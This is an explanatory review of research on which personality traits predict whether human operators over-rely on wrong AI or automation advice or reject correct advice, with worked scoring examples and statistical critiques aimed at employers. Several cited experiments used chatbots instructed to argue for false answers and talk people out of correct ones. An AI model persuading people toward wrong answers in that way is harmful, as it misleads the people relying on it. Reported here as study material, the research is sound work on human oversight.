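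The two figures imply only small effects for an employer, even though their signs differ. Choosing the more conscientious half of applicants would yield about 56 above-median performers per 100 on a monitoring job and 48 on a multitasking job, compared with 50 from choosing at random. Still, the difference is a reason to check what a new automated job involves before applying a personality score from another one.

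Neuroticism's correlations are much more consistent, at −.15 with monitoring and −.16 with multitasking. Brady and colleagues think stress is partly responsible. Of the Big Five, neuroticism had by far the strongest relationship with stress, and an earlier study by Poposki, Oswald and Chen found that neurotic people multitasked worse because they became anxious during the task. If stress were the whole explanation, people who say they tolerate stress well should multitask better, but the average correlation between stress tolerance and multitasking was only .03.

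How people coped with stress was also a good predictor of their monitoring performance. Those who concentrated on the task did better (.34), and those who tried to ignore the problem did worse (−.33). These figures are as high as the one for working memory. But the usual questionnaire asks how people coped with a task they have just done, and someone who did badly may well remember giving up. An employer would have to ask before hiring, when applicants haven't yet done the task, and their answers might predict much less.

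The result for boredom proneness, a person's general tendency to become bored, is hard to believe. Brady and colleagues report a correlation of +.31 with performance, which would mean that easily bored people did better. Yet they explain it by the difficulty of staying attentive when automation leaves little to do, and they cite research linking boredom proneness to failures of attention. Both would fit a correlation of −.31. A missing minus sign seems the most likely cause, but the positive correlation could be real, because most experiments are too short or too busy to bore anyone and restless people might do well in them. Until the sign is confirmed, an employer who screened applicants with a boredom questionnaire could reject the better ones.

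Time spent playing video games correlated .30 with performance. Nobody knows why, and Brady and colleagues criticise the popular belief that games improve mental abilities. If gamers perform better because they already had better working memory, an employer would do better to test working memory directly.

### The missing evidence on teamwork

None of these figures comes from research on human-machine teams as Brady and colleagues define them, in which teammates share goals, coordinate their work and depend on each other. Under this definition, a person who only supervises a machine or gives it tasks is not its teammate. Brady and colleagues found too few studies of traits and this kind of teamwork to include in the meta-analysis.

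Their results are therefore more relevant to overseers than to people who work alongside an AI system. For teamwork, they had to extrapolate from human teams, where agreeableness is the Big Five trait most strongly related to working well together. That may not carry over to AI, because rudeness can stop a junior officer from speaking up but doesn't affect most software that way.

Later research has not filled the gap. In 2025, *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, a series of technical reports, was still discussing which individual differences researchers should measure in such teams. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines whether multitasking skill changes how much people gain or lose from imperfect automation. But its participants supervised the automation in simulated air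 traffic control, which Brady and colleagues would not count as teamwork.

The meta-analysis's measure of performance is also too broad. An operator who fails to notice a target and one who sees it but trusts a machine that wrongly reports no target may get the same score. The correlations show who tends to do well with automation, but not who accepts its mistakes or rejects its good advice.

### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

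Employers may not be able to rely on asking people how much they trust AI. Brady and colleagues found links between traits and trust, but they used only studies that asked people to rate their trust. Agreeable people, conscientious people and those who expected automation to perform almost perfectly reported moderately more trust. Neuroticism mattered less than many would expect.

People's trust in automation depends more on its characteristics than on their own. *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found an average correlation with trust of .16 for characteristics of the person and .41 for characteristics of the automation.

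The relationship between trust and reliance is also weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both how much people trusted automation and how much they depended on it. On average, the correlation across people was "quite low". If a trait affects reliance only through trust, and both relationships are linear, the correlation between the trait and reliance is the product of the other two. With hypothetical correlations of .30 between the trait and trust and .20 between trust and reliance, the trait would correlate only .06 with reliance.

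People have ordinary reasons for not acting on their trust. Brady and colleagues point out that an operator who considers a machine reliable may overrule it when very confident of their own judgement, while an overworked operator may rely on a machine they consider mediocre. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students complained that AI systems hallucinated, reasoned superficially and were bad at mathematics. They trusted human experts more but faced social barriers to approaching them, and relied more on AI. An employer who judged these students' reliance on AI by their stated trust would have underestimated it.

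*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which people's general readiness to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. Its own experiment looks at the trust people report after each problem, on the theory that they accept more wrong advice when their trust is high and refuse more right advice when it is low. Even if that theory is correct, it is a reason to monitor trust during the work, not to test for it before hiring.

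*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a stronger link between trust and reliance on AI, but its analysis may contain an error. People checked factual claims with an AI system's help, and those who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often (*r* = .425). Yet the correlation was negative within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none (−.35, −.17 and −.35), although the −.17 could easily be due to chance. The overall correlation could still be positive if the groups that trusted the AI more on average also agreed with it more on average, but the differences between groups would have to be very large. If they were equally large for trust and for agreement, they would have to account for at least 55% of the variation in each. It would be unwise to base a hiring decision on any of these figures.

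### Scoring the two errors

The alternative is to watch what people do with advice whose correctness is known. This takes two scores:

- Over-reliance is the number of wrong outputs the operator accepts, divided by the number of wrong outputs.
- Rejection is the number of right outputs the operator refuses, divided by the number of right outputs.

Suppose three operators each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI system that is right in 80 of them. Operator A accepts all of the AI's answers. Operator B is suspicious and rejects 30 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Operator C rejects 4 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Because each case has only two possible answers, an operator who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

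| Operator | Agreement with the AI | Over-reliance | Rejection | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% (20 of 20) | 0% (0 of 80) | 80 |
| B | 54% | 20% (4 of 20) | 37.5% (30 of 80) | 66 |
| C | 82% | 30% (6 of 20) | 5% (4 of 80) | 90 |

Agreement ranks A first, C second and B last, but C makes the most correct decisions. Preferring low agreement would be worse, since it would put B first. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *O* is over-reliance and *R* is rejection, then

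agreement = *p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)*O*

correct decisions = *p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*)

Accepting a right answer from the AI raises both an operator's agreement rate and their number of correct decisions, but accepting a wrong one raises the agreement rate and lowers the number of correct decisions. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, an operator who agrees with it 82% of the time could have rejected 18 wrong answers and decided 98 cases correctly, or rejected 18 right answers and decided only 62 correctly.

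Over-reliance alone is no better a guide, because B has the lowest rate of the three but makes the most mistakes. An overseer improves on the AI's accuracy only by refusing more wrong answers than right ones. B refuses more right answers than wrong ones, and so does worse than the AI would unchecked. In signal detection theory, B's sensitivity is about 1.2 standard deviations and C's is about 2.2, so C is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A's sensitivity can't be calculated because A never refuses anything, though A might be able to spot every error if asked.

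Counting correct decisions treats both errors as equally bad, and often they are not. B becomes preferable to A once accepting a wrong answer is about twice as bad as refusing a right one, and preferable to C only if it is more than 13 times as bad. An employer should decide how the two errors compare before testing anyone, because that determines which of the three to hire.

Researchers don't always measure both over-reliance and rejection. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that used an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Of these, 13 measured over-reliance, only 8 measured rejection, and 8 used agreement rates.

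With alarm systems, the operator also has to interpret silence. Brady and colleagues distinguish compliance (acting when the system gives a signal) from reliance, which in this narrower sense means doing nothing when the system is silent. An operator might sensibly question every alarm yet never check the equipment while the alarm is quiet. Over-reliance in such a job therefore needs two scores, one for acting on false alarms and one for missing failures that the alarm didn't signal.

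### Was the operator misled or already wrong?

Both scores ignore what an operator would have answered without the AI, which matters for selection. Suppose two operators each accept the same 6 of an AI's 20 wrong answers, giving both an over-reliance rate of 30%. The first would have given those six wrong answers without help, and needs to learn more about the subject. The AI misled only the second, who had the right answer each time and abandoned it after seeing the AI's.

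Experimenters can separate the two by asking people to answer first, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. This design allows two further scores. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

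In the example, the operator who already believed the six wrong answers was right at first in the other 14 cases and kept all 14 answers, giving a relative self-reliance of 100%. The operator who gave way was right at first in all 20 cases and kept 14 answers, giving a relative self-reliance of 70%. A personality test that measures how readily people give way to machines should predict this score better than it predicts over-reliance, which also depends on how much people know.

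This kind of test is limited because many people never get to answer first at work. A claims handler, for example, may open a file and find the AI's recommendation already at the top. Having to commit to an answer probably makes people think harder, and interventions that force people to think improved their reliance on AI in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. So someone who resists bad advice in the test may still accept it at work.

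Another limitation is that 20 of the 22 experiments used people with no particular expertise, often online workers hired for the study. The measures also suit advice that people can only accept or refuse, but an operator may keep nine pages of a ten-page report drafted by an AI system and rewrite the tenth. An employer could split the draft into claims and score each one, but specialists may disagree about which claims are wrong.

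### How many errors a score needs

Over-reliance is harder to measure when the AI is good, because the score depends only on the cases where the AI is wrong. The example had 20 such cases, and C accepted the AI's output in six of them. With so few cases, C's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. B accepted it in four, which is too close to C's six to show that B is less prone to over-reliance.

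To measure a rate of around 30% to within 10 percentage points, an employer would need to see how the operator handles about 80 wrong outputs. That means 400 cases if the AI errs in 20% of them, or 8,000 if it errs in 1%. An overseer who checks 40 cases a day would need 200 working days to check 8,000.

A noisy score also makes any selection test look less predictive than it is. Suppose operators' true over-reliance rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a test correlates .30 with those rates. If each operator has faced 20 wrong outputs, the test's correlation with the measured rates will be about .25. If each has faced only five, it will be about .18. Employers can collect enough wrong outputs by planting known errors among the real cases, provided the planted errors resemble the system's real ones and somebody removes them before they reach a patient or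 customer.

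## Traits linked to accepting wrong AI advice

Few researchers who study operators' traits have counted how many wrong AI answers people accept. Most have measured something easier, such as whether people choose to use AI, how much they say they trust it, or how closely they say they would check it. None of these measures over-reliance, since a claims handler might consult an AI assistant on every file and still catch all its mistakes.

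A 2022 review, published before chatbots became common at work, covers 58 papers on personality and trust in AI, including 20 about robots and 12 about self-driving vehicles. Many of the links that researchers had predicted between traits and trust were not statistically significant. Since then, several teams have deliberately given people wrong AI advice and recorded who followed it. Their results are not encouraging for employers who hope to screen operators by questionnaire.

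### Complacency potential

In automation research, complacency means checking a machine less often than one should. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as a busy operator shifting attention from the automated task to the manual ones. This may be sensible when the machine is rarely wrong, but the operator then misses the rare failure. In one experiment they cite, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, while reliability made no difference for people with only one task.

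Complacency potential is a person's general tendency to rely on automation without checking it enough. The usual questionnaire, from the early 1990s, asks people how much they agree with statements such as that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that people can fill it in before almost any type of task, so an employer could give it to applicants. But most of the statements are about faith in particular machines, some of them obsolete, rather than about checking. Three of the questionnaire's four parts also had very low internal consistency in Merritt's sample, with reliabilities of .34 to .39 (.70 is a common minimum).

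Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements, which turned out to form two scales, one about handing work over to automation and one about monitoring it. They gave these and several older questionnaires to 475 online workers. They also asked the workers to imagine being very busy and say how often they would check the automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet.

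| Scale | A typical high scorer believes that | Correlation with intended checking |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential (original) | automated devices are safe and reliable | −.08 |
| Handing over work (new) | automation should lighten people's workload | −.07 |
| Monitoring (new) | constant checking is a waste of time | −.38 |
| Trust propensity | machines deserve trust until they fail | −.15 |
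| High expectations | automated systems always decide accurately | −.25 |
| All-or-nothing belief | a system that makes one error is broken | −.09 |

The monitoring scale did best by a wide margin, but the comparison flatters it. People who have just agreed that constant checking is a waste of time will naturally say, a few questions later, that they wouldn't check very often. Merritt and colleagues call for studies that track people's eyes or time how quickly they notice a failure, since what people say they would do in a passenger jet may differ from what they would do in one. (Their abstract gives the monitoring result as an *r* of −0.42, but that figure is a regression coefficient.)

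They also report that many earlier studies found links between the original questionnaire and real outcomes, including the detection of errors. Such outcomes are a better kind of evidence than people's statements about how much they would check. Still, a questionnaire that barely correlates with those statements is an unpromising way to predict who will miss a fault.

### Trust propensity and general attitudes

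Trust propensity is a person's general readiness to trust machines before using a particular one. The usual questionnaire has six statements, and agreeing with one of them, "For the most part, I distrust machines", lowers the score. In theory, someone who starts out trusting will check less and so accept more errors. The trait should matter most at the beginning, because experience with a system gradually replaces general expectations.

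However, most people seem to trust chatbots at first, so trust propensity may explain little about who accepts a chatbot's advice in a first conversation, when it ought to matter most. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the chatbot in their first conversation adopted its answer, which was usually but not always right. Trust fell only when people learned that the chatbot had been wrong.

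The older evidence is weak even for stated trust. Nine of the papers in the 2022 review measured people's general trust in automation, and only two of them reported that people with higher general trust also trusted a particular AI system more. Three of nine papers reported the same for readiness to trust other people.

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. Fifty computing students worked through 14 Python problems with an AI assistant that gave good suggestions for eight problems and deliberately flawed ones for six. The flaws ranged from a missing bracket to errors of logic. Beforehand, the students answered questionnaires on six subjects, including their general trust in AI for programming, their worries about trusting it and their own skill. None of these six measures correlated significantly with the share of flawed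 suggestions the students followed.

The study had only 50 participants, though, so a correlation had to reach about .28 to be significant, and the chance of detecting a true correlation of .30 was only slightly better than even. The study therefore makes a strong effect of trust propensity unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied a more open-ended task in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In their first study, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could press a button to see a plan written by AI, which they did 81% of the time. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by how closely each person's final plan resembled the AI's wording. People who thought the AI had been helpful were more likely to ask for its advice, but once they had it, none of their general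 attitudes to AI significantly predicted how much of it they used. Neither did age (correlation 0.00), gender, education or type of work.

Similarity to the AI's plan is an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because a person who copies a good plan is not over-relying on the AI. But the researchers had also secretly removed one essential step from each AI plan. People who saw the AI's plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for people who wrote their plans alone. Participants chose whether to look at the AI's plan, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People's prior confidence in themselves or in the AI was not significantly linked to whether they included the step, but so few included it that a weak link would have been hard to detect.

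### The perfect automation schema

Some people expect machines to be practically infallible. Psychologists call this the perfect automation schema and divide it into two beliefs. The first, called high expectations, is that automation can always be counted on. The second, called all-or-nothing belief, is that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all.

High expectations are the main concern for an employer worried about over-reliance, because someone who thinks errors don't happen has no reason to look for them. All-or-nothing belief probably leads people to overreact to errors instead. Merritt and colleagues describe earlier research in which only this belief predicted how steeply people's trust fell after a machine made a mistake. A total score for the schema would therefore group people who miss errors with people who overreact to them.

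The two may be difficult to separate in practice. In two earlier samples, they correlated at .05 and .38, after allowing for unreliable measurement. In Merritt's larger sample, the correlation was .60, and neither scale was satisfactorily consistent. High expectations still had the second-highest correlation with intended checking. If this held for real behaviour, 58 of every 100 people in the half with higher expectations would check less than the median, compared with 50 if expectations made no difference. That merits further research but does not justify refusing someone a job, especially since an hour with an unreliable system might well correct the belief.

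### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. A short version of the questionnaire that measures it has six statements, such as that the person prefers complex problems to simple ones or that thinking is not their idea of fun. This trait has the most plausible mechanism of any on the list. Checking an AI's answer takes effort, which people weigh against the chance of finding a mistake, so someone who enjoys that effort should check more. Pitts and colleagues cite four earlier papers to support the idea that such people accept fewer wrong recommendations.

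Need for cognition doesn't seem to affect whether people use AI in the first place. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offered people a chatbot for simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a misspelt word. Across nearly 2,000 completed tasks, need for cognition did not predict who used it (β = −0.07, *p* = .50). Judging by these figures, one extra point on the five-point scale changes the odds of using AI by somewhere between a 24% fall and a 14% rise, so the null result is fairly precise. Scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to AI predicted use better (β = 0.26), with each extra point on a ten-point scale raising the odds by about 30%.

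But these results concern use, and using a chatbot that gives the right answer is reasonable. An employer who rejected AI enthusiasts because of the second figure would be penalizing them for using the tool, with no evidence that they believe it when it is wrong.

On wrong advice itself, Pitts and colleagues found no significant link with need for cognition. Yet their other results suggest that there may have been a small one. Students who scored higher made better decisions overall (*r* = .37), and they refused fewer good suggestions (*r* = −.31). The second result is not quite large enough to produce the first. Overall decisions depended on eight good suggestions and six flawed ones, so if the two error rates were unrelated and varied equally between students,

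overall correlation = −(8 × correlation with rejection + 6 × correlation with over-reliance) / √(8² + 6²)

Using .37 and −.31 gives a correlation with over-reliance of about −.20. That would be in the expected direction, and a study of 50 people would fail to detect it more than half the time. However, the questionnaire specifically measured enjoyment of programming problems. Students who enjoy programming are usually better at it, so even this small correlation may partly reflect skill.

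### The Big Five

Personality questionnaires are the tests employers are most likely to have already. The 2022 review covered 18 papers that measured all of the Big Five traits and another 11 that measured one of them, so it can show how often each trait was linked to trust. *I Can't Take This Anymore!*, a survey of 331 Americans, instead measured how acceptable people find it when generative AI makes things up.

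In *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*, Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) tested 48 people in a setting closer to real work, a simulator in which an operator has to handle several tasks at once. They recorded performance, brain activity and answers to a complacency scale. People low in conscientiousness, high in openness or low in agreeableness were more likely to be complacent.

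| Trait | Papers up to 2021 linking it to trust in AI | Tolerance of made-up AI output | Complacency (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9 of 20 (more trust) | higher | lower |
| Openness | 8 of 19 (more trust) | higher | higher |
| Extraversion | 5 of 23 (more trust), 1 (less) | lower | no significant difference |
| Conscientiousness | 3 of 18 (more trust), 2 (less) | lower | lower |
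| Neuroticism | 3 of 21 (less trust) | no link reported | no significant difference |

Openness is the only trait whose associations run in the same direction in every column. Perhaps curious people are more willing to try new technology and forgive its mistakes, but also more easily distracted from a dull display. Agreeable people report more trust and tolerance, yet Yuan and colleagues found them less complacent. These results may be compatible because a cooperative person can think well of a machine and still check it when told to. An employer who screened out agreeable applicants for being too trusting might therefore lose some of the people who are best at checking the machine.

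The result for conscientiousness makes sense, since diligent people presumably keep checking. It fits less well with the Air Force meta-analysis. Yuan's simulator required multitasking, and conscientious people in the meta-analysis did slightly worse at it.

With 48 participants, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be significant, so a true correlation of .15 would be significant only if the study overestimated it almost twofold. Three significant traits out of five would be unlikely by chance if there were a single measure of complacency, but recording questionnaire scores, performance and brain activity creates more chances for a false positive. The direction of these effects is therefore more believable than their size, and even the direction needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

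For any given trait, fewer than half of the papers that measured it reported a link with trust, and the review's counts don't show how large those links were. The review also recorded mainly the results that researchers highlighted, which probably makes the traits look more useful than they are.

### Why trust measured after use is not a screening test

Some studies report a sizeable link between trust and reliance. *Show me the evidence* found a correlation of .425. Pitts and colleagues looked at wrong advice specifically and found that students who trusted the assistant more had followed more of its flawed suggestions (*r* = .44). An employer might conclude that a trust questionnaire would identify over-reliant applicants.

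However, both studies measured trust after the task. In Pitts's experiment, general trust in AI before the task did not significantly predict over-reliance, while trust in the assistant afterwards did. This is most likely because what happened during the task affected how participants later rated their trust. Suppose two programmers both begin with a trust of five out of seven. One knows Python well, spots most of the flawed suggestions and ends with a trust of three. The other notices nothing wrong and ends with a six. Trust after the task is then correlated with over-reliance, even though the programmers' initial ratings could not have been used to predict which of them would over-rely.

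Receiving AI advice can itself raise trust in the AI. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Because the assignment was random, the change can't be due to more trusting people choosing to get advice.

Trust also changes over time. Qu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* that drivers' trust rose while they used an automated car in a simulator, then dropped after four months. So an applicant's trust score could depend heavily on when the employer measured it.

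Stated trust and behaviour also differ with chatbots. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people talked to a chatbot that was wrong in four conversations in a row, and they learned the correct answer after each one. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer in the fifth conversation, on a question they had felt unsure about. The correlation in *Show me the evidence* is also limited because it combines the AI's correct and incorrect verdicts. People accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, so much of the behaviour that went with high trust was sensible.

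An employer who lets applicants use the system for an hour can record which wrong answers each one accepts, and would then have little need for a questionnaire asking how much they trust it.

Asking applicants to predict their own behaviour isn't a good substitute either. In Yu's research, one group said they would use AI on 33% of the simple tasks, while a separate group given the choice used it on 47%. Almost nobody expected to need AI to think of another word for "enjoy", yet 54% of those given that task used it.

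### How large the effects on wrong advice are

Of the traits measured by questionnaire, need for cognition has the best evidence from tests that include wrong advice. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave people a ten-part questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. After the researchers corrected for testing all ten parts, only need for cognition clearly predicted how far people moved towards the adviser's answer. People were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt that answer for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, though this result narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = .054). People who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were more accurate to begin with, but no better at resisting the advice.

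This result has a complication similar to the one with trust. People filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, and being talked out of several correct answers by a chatbot may make someone feel less like a keen thinker.

Finding out about a chatbot's earlier errors affected how often people gave way far more than their need for cognition (how much they enjoy thinking) did. An employer who hired only the half of applicants with the higher need for cognition would get people averaging 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. They would give way about three fewer times in every 100 disagreements with an AI than people hired at random. In the third experiment, a chatbot tried to talk people out of correct answers they felt sure of. When people got feedback after each conversation, the chatbot succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without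 feedback, it succeeded 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong.

Even the three fewer changes of mind might not be an improvement, because the 3.9-point figure covers right and wrong advice together and may reflect general stubbornness rather than an ability to spot errors. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of the 100 disagreements. If people with a high need for cognition resist good and bad advice equally, hiring them would prevent about one wrong acceptance and cause about two wrong refusals. Pitts's study suggests they don't, since students with a higher need for cognition refused fewer good suggestions, but it had only 50 students, who were answering programming questions. To settle this, researchers would need to measure the trait before people see any advice and then score their responses to right and wrong advice separately.

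## Traits linked to rejecting correct AI advice

A person who seldom accepts an AI system's wrong advice may be a good judge of its output or may simply reject most of it. A healthy sceptic rejects wrong advice far more often than right advice, while a rejecter rejects most advice of either kind. Operator C in the earlier example was a healthy sceptic, rejecting 14 of 20 wrong answers but only 4 of 80 right ones.

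In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public both rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. Some workers reject good output as a protest, but most people who reject it probably misjudge it. An employer would want to know whether these people misjudge every AI system or only the one they are using.

### Three patterns of trust

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), Guo and Yang followed trust through repeated use, whereas most researchers measure it once, before or after a task. They described three types of people. Bayesian decision makers, named after a rule for revising beliefs as evidence arrives, trust a machine more when it succeeds and less when it fails, and their trust stabilizes with experience. Oscillators' trust swings widely, while disbelievers' trust stays very low throughout.

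Chung and Yang (2024) tested whether questionnaires could predict a person's trust dynamics type in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*. Their 130 participants searched drone photographs of 100 sites for a human figure, with ten seconds for each site, while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each site and was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the version. After each site, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

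The researchers modelled each person's trust as

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Each success by the detector adds a fixed amount to *α*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *β*. The two amounts and the starting values of *α* and *β* differ from person to person. Chung and Yang then grouped people by how much they trusted the detector on average and how far their ratings differed from the model's predictions.

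| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 (70%) | 25 (19%) | 14 (11%) |
| Typical trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Followed the detector without looking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Detection score (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| Joystick score (out of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |

The average Bayesian decision maker weighted a success slightly more than a failure (2.21 against 1.88), while the average disbeliever weighted a failure about 15 times as much as a success (6.48 against 0.43). Putting these averages into the model suggests that if the detector were right 95% of the time, a disbeliever's trust would rise only from about 0.18 to 0.23 over 100 sites. It would eventually level off at about 0.56, compared with 0.96 for a Bayesian decision maker. This is an extrapolation, because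 nobody in the experiment used a detector that good.

However, the disbelievers did not necessarily reject correct alerts. They usually looked at the photographs before deciding, and their detection scores were no worse than anyone else's. They lost points on the joystick task, which they had to leave to view the photographs. Chung and Yang do not report how often each type refused a correct alert.

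Their suspicion was also fairly reasonable. In the least reliable version, 36 of the 44 "Danger" alerts were false, and in the most reliable version a third were. An employer with a system this poor might well prefer disbelievers, provided the disbelievers had time to check the alerts.

### Predicting who will be a disbeliever

Before the task, participants answered questionnaires covering 28 characteristics. Seven differed significantly between the types:

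- masculinity, here meaning belief in traditional gender roles
- positive mood
- extraversion
- neuroticism
- intellect, meaning wide interests and imagination
- performance expectancy, the belief that an automated system will improve one's work
- high expectations of automation

Disbelievers had lower expectations on both of the last two and tended to be more neurotic. Oscillators scored higher on masculinity, positive mood, extraversion and intellect, but there were only 14 of them, so a few unusual people could have produced these differences. Testing 28 characteristics would also produce one or two significant results by chance. High expectations had the clearest link, but differences between the three types account for only about 7% of the variation in people's expectations (calculated from the reported *F* of 5.08).

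Low expectations are the most believable predictor because an earlier study, Bhat and colleagues' *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), also found that disbelievers expected less of automation. Disbelievers in that study also tended to be less agreeable, but Chung and Yang found no difference in agreeableness.

Chung and Yang used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted type. The tree was right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker without using the questionnaires.

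The tree is more useful than that comparison implies for finding the unusual people, since it reportedly identified 88% of disbelievers and every oscillator. But these figures probably overstate its accuracy, because they seem to include the people used to build it, whom it would naturally classify better than new people. Chung and Yang say they built the tree on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest, which would be 26 people. No number of correct predictions out of 26 comes to the reported 70.0%, whereas 91 out of 130 does, and 22 of the 25 disbelievers is exactly 88%. Even on these figures, about half the people it labelled disbelievers or oscillators would have been Bayesian decision makers, so an employer who rejected everyone it flagged would turn away about as many ordinary applicants as unusual ones.

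### Do conscientious operators under-use automation?

Conscientious people might reject good advice because they feel responsible for the work and want to do it themselves. The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017), in which 101 university students supervised several simulated drones for an hour. In one task, they counted diamonds among other symbols laid over an aerial image. In the other, they decided whether to authorise a weapon release by checking whether hostile tanks were correctly marked in a blurry picture. An automated aid recommended an answer in both tasks and was right 80% of the time. Half the students also handled about 14 smaller tasks a minute, such as answering radio calls, while the others had far fewer.

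Under the heavier workload, more conscientious students followed the aid less often, both when counting symbols (*r* = −.35) and when authorising weapons (*r* = −.37). With a correlation of −.37, about 62 of every 100 people in the more conscientious half would rely on the aid less than the median. Under the lighter workload, conscientiousness made no significant difference. More conscientious students were also slightly less accurate under the heavier workload, but not significantly so (*r* = −.16 and −.21).

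Lin's measure of reliance is an agreement rate, so by itself it can't distinguish sceptics from rejecters. But the weapon task had only two possible answers, which makes it possible to work out the rejection rate from agreement and accuracy together. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right,

rejection = 1 − (agreement + accuracy − (1 − *p*)) / 2*p*

The students agreed with the aid 72.9% of the time and were right 75.7% of the time. Excluding tasks that ran out of time, they rejected about 20% of the right recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. Although they rejected wrong recommendations at a higher rate, their scepticism lowered their accuracy because right recommendations were four times as common. In every 100 recommendations, they rejected about 16 right ones and 11 wrong ones. They would have been right 80% of the time if they had always agreed.

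By the same rough arithmetic, the extra refusals by more conscientious students seem to have been no better than random. Under the heavier workload, students accepted about three fewer recommendations per 100 for each standard deviation increase in conscientiousness, and about 2.6 of those three were correct. Refusing three more at random would have meant losing 2.4 correct ones on average. The estimate is shaky because the link between conscientiousness and accuracy was not significant.

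For each standard deviation of expertise in action video games, students accepted about three more correct recommendations per 100 and slightly fewer wrong ones. In an earlier drone study by Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016), people with more gaming expertise relied less on an aid that was often wrong. These results suggest that experienced gamers are better at judging when to follow a machine, though gaming may not be the cause.

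Under the heavier workload, students left about two fewer weapon tasks unopened for each standard deviation increase in conscientiousness. An employer who screened out conscientious people to improve reliance on the aid might get operators who overlooked more of the work. A trust questionnaire wouldn't identify conscientious people, because they reported no less trust in the aid than others did.

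Other studies give little support to the idea that conscientious people reject automation. *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2020) reports that conscientious people were especially likely to override the automation under high demand, but it is almost certainly a second report of the same data, because it also describes 101 students and the same kind of experiment. Lin reports that Szalma and Taylor found no significant link between these traits and agreement with automation. In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, temporary states such as distress predicted performance, but personality did not. Chung and Yang's disbelievers were, if anything, slightly less conscientious than the other two types.

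Yuan and colleagues found less complacency among conscientious people, which could reflect the same behaviour. Insisting on checking a machine may look vigilant or obstinate, depending on whether the machine is right. So far, the evidence that conscientious people refuse good advice comes from one sample of students under one kind of pressure, so it would be a poor reason to reject a candidate.

### Algorithm aversion

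Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it makes better decisions than people. Dietvorst and colleagues described it in a 2015 paper, which *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) lists under the title "people erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Suppose an AI system gets 90 out of 100 claims right and a claims handler working alone gets 80 right. If the handler stops using the system after seeing one bad mistake, the next 100 claims will contain about ten more errors than if the handler had kept following it.

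Trusting a system less after an error can be sensible, especially if the error shows that the system can't handle a certain kind of case. But it is a mistake to judge the system by one vivid failure and forget that the alternative fails more often.

Earlier research linked all-or-nothing belief to a steeper loss of trust after an error. But the strength of this belief did not differ significantly between Chung and Yang's three types of participant, even though everyone in their experiment saw the detector fail at least 30 times.

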